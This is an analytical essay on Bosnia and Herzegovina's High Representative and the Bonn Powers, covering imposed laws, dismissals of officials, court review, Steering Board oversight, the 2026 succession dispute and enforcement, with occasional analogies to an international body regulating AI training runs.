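| High Representative | In office | Some notable decisions |
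|---|---|---|
| Carl Bildt | Dec 1995 – June 1997 | None; he left before the Bonn conference |
| Carlos Westendorp | June 1997 – July 1999 | Citizenship law; national flag; removal of Poplašen |
| Wolfgang Petritsch | Aug 1999 – May 2002 | Property laws; border service; removal of Ante Jelavić, the Croat member of the Presidency |
| Paddy Ashdown | May 2002 – Jan 2006 | Removal of about sixty Republika Srpska officials in one day |
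| Christian Schwarz-Schilling | Jan 2006 – July 2007 | Lifting of bans on some officials removed earlier |
| Miroslav Lajčák | July 2007 – March 2009 | New voting rules for the Council of Ministers |
| Valentin Inzko | March 2009 – July 2021 | Ban on genocide denial |
| Christian Schmidt | Aug 2021 – June 2026 | Election rules in 2022 and 2024 |

The number of decisions in a given year is a poor guide to how much power the High Representative exercised that year. A decision that created a national court counts the same as one that let a former mayor return to politics, and some later decisions reduced his involvement by lifting older bans. The falling total is still good evidence that the office became less active after 2006.

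Ashdown carried out the largest single purge on 30 June 2004, when he dismissed about sixty Republika Srpska officials and politicians. The war crimes tribunal in The Hague was still looking for Radovan Karadžić, the wartime leader of the Bosnian Serbs, and Republika Srpska had not arrested anyone the tribunal had indicted. NATO had just refused to admit Bosnia to its partnership programme for this reason. The best known of those dismissed was Kalinić, who was by then speaker of the assembly and still led his party. He had been Poplašen's first choice for prime minister in 1998.

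Few of the sixty were accused of personally hiding Karadžić. Ashdown argued largely that they ran or supported institutions that sheltered fugitives, which brings the removals close to collective punishment. Over the following year a number of indicted Serbs surrendered or were transferred to the tribunal's custody, many of them from Serbia. The removals may have hastened the surrenders, but most would quite possibly have happened anyway, because Serbia and Bosnia both wanted closer ties with the European Union and NATO, and both organisations insisted on cooperation with the tribunal. Karadžić stayed free until Serbian authorities arrested him in Belgrade in 2008.

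### Schmidt's election rules

After Ashdown, High Representatives used the powers sparingly for about fifteen years. Schmidt reversed this. On 2 October 2022, shortly after the polls closed in Bosnia's general election, he announced that he had changed the Federation's constitution and the state's election law.

The changes concerned the House of Peoples, the upper chamber of the Federation's parliament. Voters elect assemblies in the Federation's ten cantons, and these assemblies choose the chamber's members. Schmidt enlarged the chamber from 58 seats to 80, changed how the cantons share them, and set new procedures to prevent one party from blocking the formation of a government. He did this after people had voted for the cantonal assemblies but before the upper house seats were allocated. Schmidt could argue that announcing the changes before the vote would have interfered with the campaign,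 but a parliament that changed the rules at that point would face accusations of rigging.

Even the governments behind him reacted differently. ConstitutionNet's *The Bonn Powers in Bosnia and Herzegovina* reports that the American embassy called the changes urgent and necessary. The British ambassador blamed a lack of sincere leadership in Bosnia. The European Union's office in Bosnia only took note of the changes and added that the decision was the High Representative's alone.

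The new procedures, which Schmidt had imposed to break a deadlock, were not enough to form a new government. The Federation had been run by a caretaker government since the previous election, in 2018, and in the spring of 2023 one of the Entity's vice-presidents was still withholding the signature that a new government needed. Less than seven months after imposing the procedures, Schmidt suspended part of the Federation's constitution for a day so that the government could take office without the signature. Later that year he made it a crime to defy his decisions.

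He imposed his next large package, on the conduct of elections, in March 2024. Verfassungsblog's *The High Representative Strikes Again* (2024) judged that the reforms substantially improved transparency and reduced party influence over elections. It considered them desirable for Bosnia's bid to join the European Union but warned that imposing them deepened political divisions.

The general election of 4 October 2026 gives some evidence of how reforms of this kind work out, as it was the first to use electronic voter identification and ballot scanners throughout the country. The High Representative's own report on the period, published in Slobodna Bosna's *OGLASIO SE OHR* (2026), gives a success rate of more than 97 per cent for biometric identification and only minor differences between the electronic results and a hand count. Bosnian officials ran the equipment at some 5,200 polling stations,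 which suggests that domestic institutions can adopt a contested reform once it is in place. But turnout fell sharply, from 50.43 per cent in 2022 to 42.02 per cent, and the High Representative concedes that the new identification system may be part of the reason. His office also has an obvious interest in a favourable verdict.

Since Schmidt's departure, Crishock has held the office's powers temporarily. In July 2026 he insisted that he had the full authority of a High Representative, including the Bonn Powers, but wanted Bosnian politicians to solve the country's problems themselves, according to Oslobođenje's *Crishock kaže da može koristiti bonske ovlasti* (2026). The Steering Board then missed its own July deadline for choosing a permanent successor, as Oslobođenje's *Stiglo zvanično saopštenje PIC-a* (2026) reported. In his October report to the UN, Crishock warned that policies pursued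 from Republika Srpska could lead to the country's de facto dissolution, according to Sarajevo Times' *Crishock in UN Report* (2026).

Republika Srpska's leaders took their complaints about past decisions to Moscow, Washington, Tel Aviv and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe in Vienna. Kulaga Simić (2026) reported this approvingly in *Kucnuo čas za skidanje bonskih okova*, an article for a Banja Luka newspaper. Some of the decisions are more than twenty years old.

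### Homes returned, police unreformed

The clearest success of the Bonn Powers is probably the return of homes. People who fled or were driven out during the war left behind houses and flats, and local authorities gave many of these to displaced families from their own side. The peace agreement promised the owners their property back. Under heavy foreign pressure, both Entities passed laws to that effect in 1998, but these had loopholes, and municipal officials were reluctant to evict their own voters to make way for people from another ethnic group.

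In October 1999 Petritsch imposed amendments that closed many of the loopholes and made the two Entities' rules consistent. The next month he removed 22 officials in one day, several of them for obstructing returns. Foreign agencies then monitored progress in each municipality and published the figures. Roughly 200,000 households claimed their homes. About a fifth had them back by the end of 2000 and more than nine in ten by the end of 2003, a reversal of wartime seizures that few countries have matched in scale.

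Many owners who got their homes back sold them and stayed where they were, particularly if they would have belonged to a small minority in their old town. The UN refugee agency recorded the millionth return in September 2004, about half the number of people the war had displaced. The imposed amendments were probably necessary, since officials had used the gaps in the old laws for years, but they would have achieved little without local housing offices to process claims, police to carry out evictions, and foreign staff in the field to notice when either stopped.

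Police reform went badly by comparison. Bosnia had separate police forces in each Entity, and Ashdown wanted to bring them under the state. The European Union made this a condition for a closer agreement with Bosnia. It wanted the state to control police budgets and legislation, and police districts to follow practical needs even where they crossed the boundary between the Entities. Republika Srpska saw its police as a foundation of its autonomy and refused, and years of negotiation followed.

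Ashdown left office without a settlement. In October 2007 Lajčák tried to ease the deadlock by imposing voting rules that made it harder for ministers to block the Council of Ministers by staying away. The state government's prime minister, a Bosnian Serb, resigned in protest. In April 2008 parliament passed two police laws, but these mainly created agencies to coordinate the existing forces and left the Entities in charge of their own police. The European Union accepted the laws and signed its agreement with Bosnia in June.

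No High Representative imposed a unified police force, though any of them could have done so on paper. One difficulty was that thousands of Republika Srpska police officers would have had to take orders from new superiors, and the Entity's government would have told them not to. The European Union also wanted proof that Bosnia's politicians could agree on a reform, which an imposed law could not have provided. Property claims were easier to enforce because each concerned a particular home and a particular official, whom the High Representative could dismiss for refusing to act. Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs also all had homes to reclaim, so every group had something to gain.

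In AI regulation, voiding a licence for one training run is closer to a property claim, because the data centre is identifiable and the developer must stop doing something. Creating a licensing authority in a country that does not want one is more like police reform, because people inside the country must run the new institution in good faith.

### Did imposition teach politicians to wait?

The most influential criticism of the Bonn Powers concerns their effect on Bosnian politics. *Travails of the European Raj* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2003), by Gerald Knaus and Felix Martin, compared the High Representative's position with British rule in India. Knaus and Martin argued that powers meant for a post-war emergency had kept growing after it ended. Politicians who know that a foreigner will act in their place have little reason to compromise. They can take the hardest line, let the High Representative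 impose the unpopular law, and then denounce him for it. On this view, voters suffer too, because they cannot reward or punish anyone for decisions that no Bosnian made.

More recent critics say much the same. *The Legacy of Christian Schmidt* (Ilanković, 2026), an analysis for a Hungarian government institute, argues that the Bonn Powers created a paradox "between external supervision and domestic democratic development" from the beginning. OHR is sensitive to this criticism and describes its governing principle as "domestic responsibility", which asks Bosnia's officials and citizens to take charge of their own problems. That principle is difficult to combine with a standing power to overrule them.

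Defenders reply that the alternative to an imposed law was usually no law. In the late 1990s, many politicians who could veto legislation had been enemies in the war. Poplašen would have been obstructive even without a High Representative. He was blocking a majority in his own Entity's assembly, and he kept doing so after Westendorp made it clear that he might step in.

The citizenship law offers a little support to both sides. Under threat of imposition, parliament passed two of the three laws within a day of the deadline. If members had learned to leave everything to foreigners, they could have let all three fail, so the threat seems to have produced votes. But the law that failed was the most contentious of the three, and members who disliked it could leave Westendorp to take the blame. The example is weak evidence either way, because it was the first use of the power and the charge is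 about habits that form over years.

The quiet years after 2006 look like a better test of Knaus and Martin's argument. If imposition had been the main obstacle to compromise, Bosnia's politicians should have agreed on more once it became rare, but they did not obviously do so. Attempts at constitutional reform failed repeatedly, and Beglerović (2022) judges in *The Role, Expectations and Challenges of High Representative* that by 2022 the country was in its greatest existential crisis since the war. This counts against the simplest version of the argument.

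It does not refute the argument, because the High Representative never gave up the power. A politician in 2012 could still hope or fear that the High Representative would use it again, and in 2022 he did. Bad habits may also continue after their cause is gone. Other things changed at the same time, including the rise of Dodik as a nationalist leader and the weakening prospect of joining the European Union, and either could have caused deadlock even without the Bonn Powers.

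Comparing imposed laws with laws that parliament passed would not settle the question either. High Representatives mostly stepped in where the parties were already stuck, so imposed laws tend to concern the most bitter disputes whether or not imposition makes disputes worse. The record does allow judgements about particular decisions. Owners got their homes back much faster after 1999 than before, and the Federation got a government in 2023 when one missing signature was blocking it. But the evidence cannot show whether Bosnia would have a healthier parliament today if Westendorp had never imposed anything, because there is no otherwise identical country to compare it with.

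The same incentive could arise with AI. A government under pressure from its own AI companies might license a dangerous training run and count on the international body to stop it. The government would keep the companies' goodwill, and the international body would get the blame. This would be tolerable if the body caught every such run. But it might miss one, and by then the national regulator would have stopped trying to refuse them.

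## Who oversees the High Representative?

Paddy Ashdown wrote in 2007 that the Bonn Powers were extraordinary by any standard and "not subject to appeal or review". He was nearly right, but a group of governments chooses the High Representative and pays for the office, and Bosnia's Constitutional Court checks whether imposed laws fit the constitution. No court has been able to reinstate a dismissed official, and since June 2026 the governments have failed to agree on who should hold the post.

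### A board chaired by the official it guides

The full Peace Implementation Council (PIC) rarely meets. By 2010 it had met at ministerial level only seven times, so in practice the Steering Board supervises the High Representative. Its members' ambassadors in Sarajevo meet often, sometimes weekly. Their political directors, senior officials from the foreign ministries, normally come to Sarajevo in June and December. The statements collected in OHR's *Peace Implementation Council* mostly follow this calendar, and the ambassadors issue extra ones when something goes wrong between the main meetings.

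The High Representative chairs the board of governments that guides him. This is sensible for coordinating policy but poorly suited to investigating a complaint against him.

The board gives the High Representative political guidance but has no legal control over him. He consults its members and needs their support afterwards, but neither Annex 10 nor the Bonn conclusions require a board vote on his decisions or let the board annul them. The European Union could therefore distance itself from Schmidt's 2022 election changes, even though EU bodies hold two of the board's seats.

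A government that objects to a decision can still put pressure on the office. It can criticise the decision in public, which encourages Bosnian politicians to ignore it. It can also withhold money. In 2009 the European Union paid 53 per cent of the office's €11.3 million budget, and the United States and Japan were the next largest contributors. The budget has since fallen by about half. Governments also lend the office most of its foreign staff, and each can recall its own. These measures affect the whole office, so they are too imprecise to correct a single bad decision.

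The European Union was long the dominant member. In 2010, when Britain still belonged to it, EU states and institutions held six of the eleven seats, and they met before the ambassadors' weekly meeting to agree on a common position. Every permanent High Representative has been European, and the Europeans got at least three of the first seven appointed over American opposition.

### Russia's footnotes and the dispute over Schmidt

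The board tries to work by consensus, but for years it published statements that one member rejected. In a December 2018 communiqué, the Peace Implementation Council (2018) reaffirmed its full support for the High Representative and told Bosnia's Entities that they had no right to secede. A note at the end reads, "The Russian Federation does not join this Communique." The Peace Implementation Council's *Statement by the Ambassadors of the Steering Board*, which defended Bosnia's state-level institutions for defence, taxation and the judiciary, includes a similar note that Russia did not agree.

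The footnotes suited both sides for a while. Russia could record its objection without losing its seat, and the other members could speak in the board's name without giving Russia a veto. Footnotes work well enough for statements, which a government can disown, but badly for appointments, because a High Representative whom one member does not recognise still has to deal with politicians who look to that member for support.

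In May 2021 the board chose Schmidt, a former German agriculture minister, over the objection of Russia, which argued that he could not take office without the UN Security Council's approval. Russia had some basis for this, because Annex 10 provides for a High Representative "appointed consistent with relevant United Nations Security Council resolutions". The Council had also agreed by resolution to the appointments of Bildt, Westendorp and several of their successors, including Schmidt's immediate predecessor, Inzko.

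Schmidt's supporters replied that an appointment could be consistent with existing resolutions without a new one. This is the more natural reading of the words, and no resolution had made the Council's approval a condition. But Russia had the better argument from practice, because governments had gone to some trouble to obtain the Council's agreement, which suggests that it was more than a courtesy.

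In July Russia and China proposed a resolution that would have ended the High Representative's special powers at once and closed the office a year later. Only those two voted for it, and the other thirteen Council members abstained. Russia then withdrew from the board's meetings. Schmidt took office on 1 August, and from then on Republika Srpska's leaders treated him as a private German citizen with no authority in Bosnia.

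After Russia withdrew, the board no longer had to include Russian footnotes, but the Security Council became the only body where all the major outside powers discuss Bosnia together. The High Representative sends a report to the UN twice a year. The October 2026 report, which Slobodna Bosna published, cites Resolution 1031 as its basis, and the next is due in May 2027. Council members can use these reports to question or attack the office. They would need a resolution to give the High Representative an order, and any of the five permanent members can veto one. The veto therefore prevents the Council from either renewing its support for the Bonn Powers or restricting them.

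### The "5+2" conditions for closing the office

In June 2006 the board announced that it would close the office within a year, but eight months later it postponed the closure because Bosnia's political situation was getting worse. In February 2008 it replaced fixed dates with five objectives and two conditions for closure, which diplomats call "5+2".

The objectives require Bosnia to settle which public property belongs to the state and which to lower levels of government, and to do the same for military property. Bosnia must also carry out the arbitrators' final decision on Brčko, make its public finances sustainable and entrench the rule of law. One of the two conditions was met in June 2008, when Bosnia signed an agreement with the European Union. The other is a positive assessment of the country by the board, based on full compliance with the peace agreement.

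This last condition leaves the decision to the board. Bosnia could complete all five objectives and still have a High Representative if the board thought the peace agreement was in danger. The list also gives Bosnian politicians who want the office to stay a reason to leave at least one objective unfinished. Republika Srpska's leaders want the office to close and could bring that closer by agreeing to a law on state property, but they would have to give up much of the Entity's claim to the property on its territory.

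The issue of state property was still unresolved at the end of 2026. *Crishock upozorio na blokirane investicije i zatražio zakon o državnoj imovini* (Ajnadžić, 2026) reports that on 2 December Crishock called a law on it an urgent obligation of the state institutions and the only comprehensive way to release blocked investment projects. He asked parliament to pass one, as the office had several times before. The High Representative could in theory impose the law himself and remove one of the obstacles to his own departure. The board would then have to decide whether a settlement that Bosnia's politicians had not accepted was the "acceptable and sustainable" one it had asked for.

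### Reviewing an imposed law

The Constitutional Court had to decide early on whether it could hear a case about an imposed law. On 13 January 2000 Petritsch imposed a law creating a state border service. His order, OHR's *Decision imposing the Law on State Border Service* (2000), used the same formula as the citizenship law, which allowed parliament only to adopt the text unchanged. On 7 February eleven members of the lower house asked the court to examine whether his action was legal, according to OHR's *Brief submitted on behalf of the High Representative*.

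The case was awkward for the judges because treating the law as the act of an international official would put it outside their power and let a foreigner write Bosnian law without regard for the Bosnian constitution. But if they claimed power over the official himself, they would be ruling on the peace agreement and on Security Council resolutions.

In November 2000, the Constitutional Court of Bosnia and Herzegovina described the High Representative's position as a "functional duality" (case U 9/00). His mandate is international, but when he legislates he acts as a Bosnian authority in place of the national ones. The laws he makes are therefore Bosnian laws, and the court can check them against the constitution as if parliament had passed them. But the judges expressly declined to review his powers under Annex 10, the Security Council resolutions and the Bonn conclusions, or how he exercised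 them.

So the court can review whether Bosnia's parliament could lawfully have passed a border service law with this content, but not whether the High Representative had the right to pass one or whether parliament deserved more time. The eleven members mostly wanted a ruling on those last two questions. The court ruled on the law's content instead, and upheld it.

*In general*, the Constitutional Court of Bosnia and Herzegovina's digest of its case law, notes that under the ruling the law's origin does not change its legal status and parliament is free to modify the whole text in future. This is hard to reconcile with Petritsch's demand that parliament adopt the law without amendments. But an imposed law is easier to keep than to replace, because to change it parliament would need a majority that could survive the Entity and ethnic vetoes, and Petritsch had imposed this law because no such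 majority existed.

It is less clear how independent the review has been. *The High Representative's Assault on Judicial Independence* quotes Joseph Marko, an Austrian law professor who sat on the court as one of its foreign judges, describing a "tacit consensus" that the court "will always confirm the merits of his [the High Representative's] legislation". The page was published by the RS Government, an obvious opponent of the office. According to the page, Marko also said that the High Representative had made his wishes known directly to judges. The page adds that the court usually asked for the High Representative's opinion before ruling on his powers, but this is much less troubling, since courts normally hear from the party whose act is in dispute.

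Republika Srpska's government has a motive to select damaging quotations, but Marko was an insider with no evident interest in discrediting his own court. If he was right, the judges obtained the power to review imposed laws on the understanding that they would not strike one down. The ruling may still have had some value, because a High Representative who knows that judges will check his laws against the constitution has to draft them with it in mind, even if he expects the court to uphold them.

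The court is also under attack over its foreign judges, who hold three of its nine seats and whom the president of the European Court of Human Rights appoints. Republika Srpska's assembly has demanded that they leave, and it has not filled vacancies that it is responsible for filling. According to Federalna's *Crishock nakon sjednice PIC-a* (2026), Crishock replied that the constitution determines the court's composition and that anyone who wants to change it should propose an amendment to parliament. He also called on the assembly to elect the missing judges.

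### Dismissed officials and the search for a remedy

The compromise in U 9/00 did not help people who had been removed from their jobs. A removal order is not a law, so the court could not check its content against the constitution as it would a law's.

By March 2005, the Venice Commission, a group of constitutional lawyers who advise the Council of Europe, had examined the problem. It accepted that Bosnia had needed an outsider with wide powers just after the war, but concluded that the arrangement was incompatible with democracy and sovereignty in the long run and became more questionable the longer it lasted. Its strongest criticism was of dismissals, which it said should follow a fair hearing, rest on serious grounds and sufficient proof, be proportionate to the offence and be open to appeal. Dismissing an elected politician, it added, needed an especially strong justification because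 it also affects the politician's voters.

The commission recommended phasing the powers out. In the meantime, it wanted a panel of independent lawyers to advise on decisions that directly affected individuals. Although the High Representative would have been free to reject the panel's advice, no such panel seems to have been set up.

Dragan Kalinić, the speaker who lost his post in Ashdown's 2004 purge, and Milorad Bilbija, an intelligence official in Banja Luka removed the same year, went to the Constitutional Court. In decision AP-953/05 of 8 July 2006, the court found a breach of Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which entitles people whose rights have been violated to an effective remedy before a national authority.

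The judges held that Bosnia had a duty to do something about the missing remedy, including raising it with the international authorities behind the High Representative. They did not cancel the removals or rule on whether Kalinić and Bilbija deserved them. The ruling was cautious, but Bosnia could fulfil its duty only by finding someone to review the High Representative's decisions.

Christian Schwarz-Schilling, who was by then High Representative, answered on 23 March 2007 with a binding order. OHR's *Order on the Implementation of the Decision of the Constitutional Court* (2007) cites as its legal basis the two clauses in Annex 10 on final interpretation and on resolving difficulties. According to OHR's *High Representative Issues Order Concerning Implementation of Constitutional Court Decision AP-953/05*, the Presidency was to send the High Representative, as chair of the Steering Board,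 every matter that the court wanted international authorities to consider. That would include a complaint that nobody could review the High Representative's own decisions.

The rest of the order was harsher. Schwarz-Schilling announced that he would treat any attempt to set up a domestic review of his decisions as an attempt to undermine the peace agreement. He also required Bosnia's courts to reject any case challenging a High Representative's decision unless the High Representative had agreed to it beforehand. According to Knoll (2007), in *Bosnia*, the order rested on the argument that carrying out the court's ruling would have breached Article 25 of the UN Charter, which requires states to comply with the Security Council's decisions. Knoll warned that ruling by command could do lasting harm to democratic development.

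There is a case for giving the High Representative some protection from domestic courts. International officials usually have immunity, and judges in Bosnia may face pressure from politicians the High Representative has removed. By 2007 High Representatives had removed well over a hundred people, whose lawsuits could have tied up the office for years. But an organisation that claims immunity is normally expected to offer some other way to complain, such as a tribunal for its employees. Schwarz-Schilling blocked challenges in national courts without creating an international alternative. This is odd, since he lifted some of his predecessors' bans.

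The last legal route was the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. In *Berić*, a group of dismissed officials brought a case against Bosnia, complaining among other things that they had received no fair hearing and had no remedy. In October 2007 the court refused to hear the case. The judges reasoned that the High Representative's powers came from the Security Council, which had kept ultimate control, so the removals were legally acts of the United Nations. The court can judge only parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, which the UN has never joined.

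No court could give someone in Kalinić's position a remedy. The Constitutional Court agreed that he should have one but could not supply it, and the High Representative forbade Bosnia to create one. The Strasbourg court attributed his removal to the UN, which was outside its jurisdiction and has no court that hears such cases. The weakest of the courts' reasons was probably Strasbourg's view that the Security Council had kept ultimate control, since the Council had never reversed a High Representative's decision. Inzko lifted Kalinić's ban in August 2009, but OHR insisted that the original decision remained valid.

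A company could end up in the same position if an international AI body stopped its training run. Its own country's courts might refuse to judge an international decision. Or they might borrow the idea of functional duality, treat the cancelled licence as a matter of national law and restore it, so a sympathetic judge could undo the override. An international panel that had to hear both sides within a few weeks, with the run paused in the meantime, would avoid both outcomes. The Venice Commission made its proposal seven years after the first removals in Bosnia. Creating a panel with real power would have been far easier at the start, before there were many past decisions for it to threaten.

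### When is it legitimate to overrule elected politicians?

Courts judge whether a decision is lawful. Harold Lasswell, a political scientist, and Myres McDougal, a lawyer, developed a broader test of whether it is legitimate. They distinguished decisions that have authority from those that rest on force or convenience. In their account, a decision has authority if the people whom the community expects to decide make it through established procedures, by criteria the community recognises, and with enough power to make it effective. They also considered a decision more legitimate the more widely the affected groups share in its benefits, which makes legitimacy a matter of degree.

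In Bosnia, the Dayton agreement provides the established procedures. The affected groups include the voters, the state and Entity governments, and the outside powers with a stake in the peace. Imposing a law or removing a politician overrides people whom voters elected, so it needs a strong justification. On this test, the High Representative has that justification if the decision is a last resort and serves an aim that the parties accepted at Dayton: keeping the peace, making the democratic process work or protecting human rights. Observers can then check the judgement by looking at whether people complied with the order, protested against it or ignored it.

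The laws that returned homes to their owners are easy to justify as necessary for peace and democracy. Economic decisions, which made up 95 of the 895 decisions High Representatives had made by the end of 2009, are harder to justify. A law on foreign investment may be a good idea, but Bosnia could have remained peaceful and democratic without it. The design of the national flag, which Westendorp imposed in February 1998, is also a doubtful case.

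Removals and suspensions made up 183 of the 895 decisions, and the early ones varied widely. In March 1998 Westendorp dismissed the Croat mayor of Stolac for obstructing the return of Bosniak refugees. The mayor blamed the Bosniaks but resigned at once, and his party named a successor the next day. In April Westendorp removed the deputy mayor of Drvar, another town under Croat control, the day after two elderly Serbs were murdered there and before anyone had established who was responsible. Croat residents rioted and set fire to the offices of the international police, and NATO-led troops had to restore order.

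That October Westendorp removed Dragan Čavić, a member of Republika Srpska's assembly, for saying that NATO air strikes on Yugoslavia would also affect the Entity and undermine the Dayton agreement. Čavić's party replied that many other politicians had said the same, and he kept his seat. Petritsch lifted the ban nine months later. Čavić was later president of Republika Srpska while Ashdown was High Representative. His removal fails the test on almost every count, because it punished an opinion, served nobody's interests except perhaps the High Representative's, and did not take effect.

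The test has a serious weakness because it treats compliance as evidence. The mayor of Stolac may have resigned because he accepted the decision, or because he saw no chance of winning. Ashdown argued that the strongest check on his power was the people of Bosnia, on whose consent it ultimately depended. The legal scholar Rebecca Everly found this a poor substitute for proper institutions, and compared it to a ruler's claim to be accountable because his subjects could always revolt.

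Opinion polls are better evidence than silence, but they are hard to interpret. In a 2009 Gallup survey, 60 per cent of Bosniaks and 59 per cent of Croats considered the office necessary, while 63 per cent of Serbs did not. Weighted by population, more Bosnians supported the office than opposed it. But Bosnia's constitution is designed to prevent two of its peoples from outvoting the third on important matters, and by that standard the overall figure matters less than the opposition of most Serbs.

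The test is more useful as a guide to procedure. If authority depends on recognised criteria and established procedures, a High Representative can increase that authority by holding a hearing, accepting written arguments from everyone affected, and publishing a decision that answers the other side and cites the obligation breached. Westendorp moved some way towards this. His letters to the mayors in 1998 were brief and personal. He argued his decision on Poplašen at length, but still held no hearing.

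### The succession dispute of 2026

After Schmidt's resignation, the political directors met in Sarajevo on 3 and 4 June but failed to agree on a successor. Schmidt urged the members to keep negotiating until the end of the month so that he could hand over smoothly, Xinhua reported.

The dispute was unusual because it did not involve Russia. *Propao dogovor u BiH, objavljeno tko privremeno mijenja Christiana Schmidta* (Mavrak, 2026) reports that the United States pressed the board to accept Antonio Zanardi Landi, an Italian diplomat, and that several European governments objected. On 30 June the board settled instead on Crishock, Schmidt's American deputy, who took over the next day.

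The Europeans' candidate was René Troccaz of France. *Upravni odbor PIC-a i dalje bez odluke o novom visokom predstavniku* (Mavrak, 2026) explained that they thought he would represent the European Union's interests in Bosnia better than Zanardi Landi. Both men were Europeans, so the Americans were contesting who chooses the High Representative, not the custom that a European holds the post.

The day before the board's own deadline of 14 July, Kaja Kallas, the European Union's foreign policy chief, said the best solution would be a European candidate who could bring Bosnia to the point where it no longer needed a High Representative (Federalna, *PIC ponovo o visokom predstavniku, Kallas zagovara evropskog kandidata*, 2026). The board met the next day and again made no decision, its third failure in six weeks by Radio Slobodna Evropa's count (*Vijeće za provođenje mira u BiH i dalje bez dogovora*).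 The ambassadors promised to appoint a "jointly acceptable candidate" as soon as possible. They also noted, "without objections", that Crishock would continue to carry out the mandate (Federalna, *Ambasadori UO PIC-a*, 2026).

Neither side had changed its position when the political directors returned to Sarajevo on 1 December. The United States and Italy supported Zanardi Landi. Slobodna Bosna's *SARAJEVO U CENTRU DIPLOMATSKE BITKE* (2026) reported that France, Germany and Britain supported Troccaz but might consider another candidate from an EU country. It also cited a report by the American news site Semafor that Alexander Alden, a senior adviser to the US secretary of state, had lobbied for Zanardi Landi. Because Italy sided with the United States, the European Union could no longer rely on its members to vote together on the board, as they had in earlier disputes.

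The meeting ended on 2 December without an appointment. Crishock told reporters that consultations were continuing, that he was confident they would succeed, and that the board could appoint someone before its next regular meeting. The directors had also met members of Bosnia's Presidency to discuss the aftermath of the October elections. Željka Cvijanović, the Bosnian Serb politician who had called for the office to close, did not attend, according to a headline from Federalna.

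Russia's objection to Schmidt also applies to Crishock, since the board chose him in the same way. Republika Srpska can add that he holds the post only because the board could not agree on anybody else. This makes little legal difference to the Bonn Powers, whose validity depends on what happened before June. But it must be politically harder for Crishock to impose a controversial law when the governments backing him cannot agree on his replacement.

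The board's members also differ about how the office should end. Kallas wants one more High Representative to finish the job, while the United States embassy has talked of reconsidering the international presence. Officially, the "5+2" conditions still apply, as Federalna's *Počelo dvodnevno zasjedanje Upravnog odbora PIC-a* (2026) noted at the start of the December meeting. But the board wrote the conditions and decides when Bosnia has met them, so the next High Representative could considerably influence how strictly it applies them. This may be why Washington has disagreed with Paris, Berlin and London for half a year about whom to appoint.

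The deadlock has favored the American side, because Schmidt's deputy happened to be American and runs the office until it ends. An international AI body would face the same problem on a larger scale if the United States and China both had to approve its director. The rule for covering a vacancy would then matter nearly as much as the rule for appointing a director. If a deputy takes over with full powers, the deputy's home country has less reason to compromise. If the powers lapse, any government that expects to be overruled can prevent it by refusing to agree on a director.

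## Why were the decisions obeyed, and what happened when they were defied?

The High Representative has no police, soldiers or prison. He does not command the foreign troops in Bosnia, and Article II.9 of Annex 10, in OHR's text, forbids him to "interfere in the conduct of military operations". He may exchange information and attend meetings with the force's commander. The UN police mission was little help after the war, since its roughly 2,000 officers were unarmed and could not arrest anyone.

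The American military wanted this separation at Dayton because it expected to leave Bosnia after about a year and did not want a civilian to draw its soldiers into police work. As a result, every imposed law and dismissal needed somebody else to carry it out, often a Bosnian official whose own superiors opposed it.

### Troops, money and clerks

Foreign troops were the most visible support for the High Representative, and their numbers fell by 99 per cent between 1996 and 2012.

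| Date | Force | Approximate number of troops |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1996 | NATO-led | 60,000 |
| 1997 | NATO-led | 32,000 |
| 2001 | NATO-led | 20,000 |
| December 2004 | European Union (EUFOR) | 7,000 |
| 2007 | EUFOR | 2,500 |
| 2012 | EUFOR | 600 |
| 2022 | EUFOR | 1,100 |
| March 2025 | EUFOR | 1,500, with reserves |

The foreign soldiers seldom enforced a decision themselves, but mattered mainly because a dismissed politician could not hope to keep his job by armed force. There was about one soldier for every 60 inhabitants in early 1996 and one for every 6,000 in 2012. The EU force took over from NATO's in December 2004 and also acts under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, as Federalna's *UŽIVO* (2026) notes. But a force of 600 can do little more than watch and call for help. The EU called up its reserves in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, and again in 2025.

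Foreign governments also attached conditions to aid. Donors planned to spend about $5.1 billion on rebuilding Bosnia between 1996 and 1999. Republika Srpska got only around 2 per cent of the first year's aid because its leaders would not cooperate, and much more after Dodik became its prime minister in January 1998. The money offered today has much less influence. In the spring of 2025 Bosnia could not get a first payment of €70 million from the EU because its politicians had not agreed on a list of reforms, according to Schmidt's report to the UN (forwarded to the Security Council in Guterres, 2025, *Letter dated 1 May 2025 from the Secretary-General*). The payment was worth about €20 per inhabitant. The state government adopted the list only in late September, after the country had lost some of the money, as Schmidt wrote in OHR's *68th Report of the High Representative* (2025).

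Travel bans and asset freezes put pressure on individuals. In January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned eight people for helping to organise Republika Srpska Day, a holiday that Bosnia's Constitutional Court had declared unconstitutional. American sanctions hurt even people who own nothing in the United States, because Bosnian banks need access to dollar payments and tend to close the accounts of anyone on the list. The EU can adopt sanctions only unanimously, and Hungary's government shielded Dodik from them. Germany and Austria banned him from entry on their own in April 2025.

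The prospect of joining the EU was once a strong incentive to comply too. In 2011 Republika Srpska's assembly called a referendum on the state court and the High Representative's decisions. Catherine Ashton, then the EU's foreign policy chief, flew to Banja Luka and offered talks about the judiciary, and Dodik dropped the vote. The incentive has since weakened. In March 2024 the EU agreed to open membership negotiations but wanted Bosnia to pass four laws first. Parliament had passed two of them by April 2025, and OHR's *69th Report of the High Representative* (2026) records no progress on the other two a year later.

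Most decisions, though, depended on Bosnian officials doing their ordinary jobs. Payments under one recent order show who obeyed. On 24 April 2025 Schmidt suspended all public funding for Dodik's party, the Alliance of Independent Social Democrats (SNSD), and for an allied party, and told every level of government to pay the money into a special account at the central bank instead. By 3 October the account held 104,571 convertible marks, or about €53,000. OHR reported that the state, the Federation and the district of Brčko were carrying out the order. Banks in Republika Srpska had sent only about 5,000 marks, less than a twentieth of the total. The Entity's assembly had passed a law that abolished party funding but kept payments to the parties' groups of deputies, and its budget still set aside 210,000 marks for such groups.

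The order had the same legal force in both Entities, so the law cannot explain the difference. Officials in the Federation had no reason to protect Dodik's party, while those in Republika Srpska worked for a government that his party ran.

Schmidt had more success in July 2025 with an order about a much larger sum. Republika Srpska had cancelled a concession for two hydropower plants, and international arbitrators awarded the Slovenian investors €39.8 million plus interest. The Entity did not pay, so the investors made claims against the state's property, including central bank buildings and the air traffic agency's income. Schmidt allocated 120 million marks to the debt from a reserve of road-toll revenue not yet divided between the Entities, presuming that this was Republika Srpska's share. He did not need Republika Srpska's cooperation, because it had never received the money. The investors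 then stopped their claims against the state institutions.

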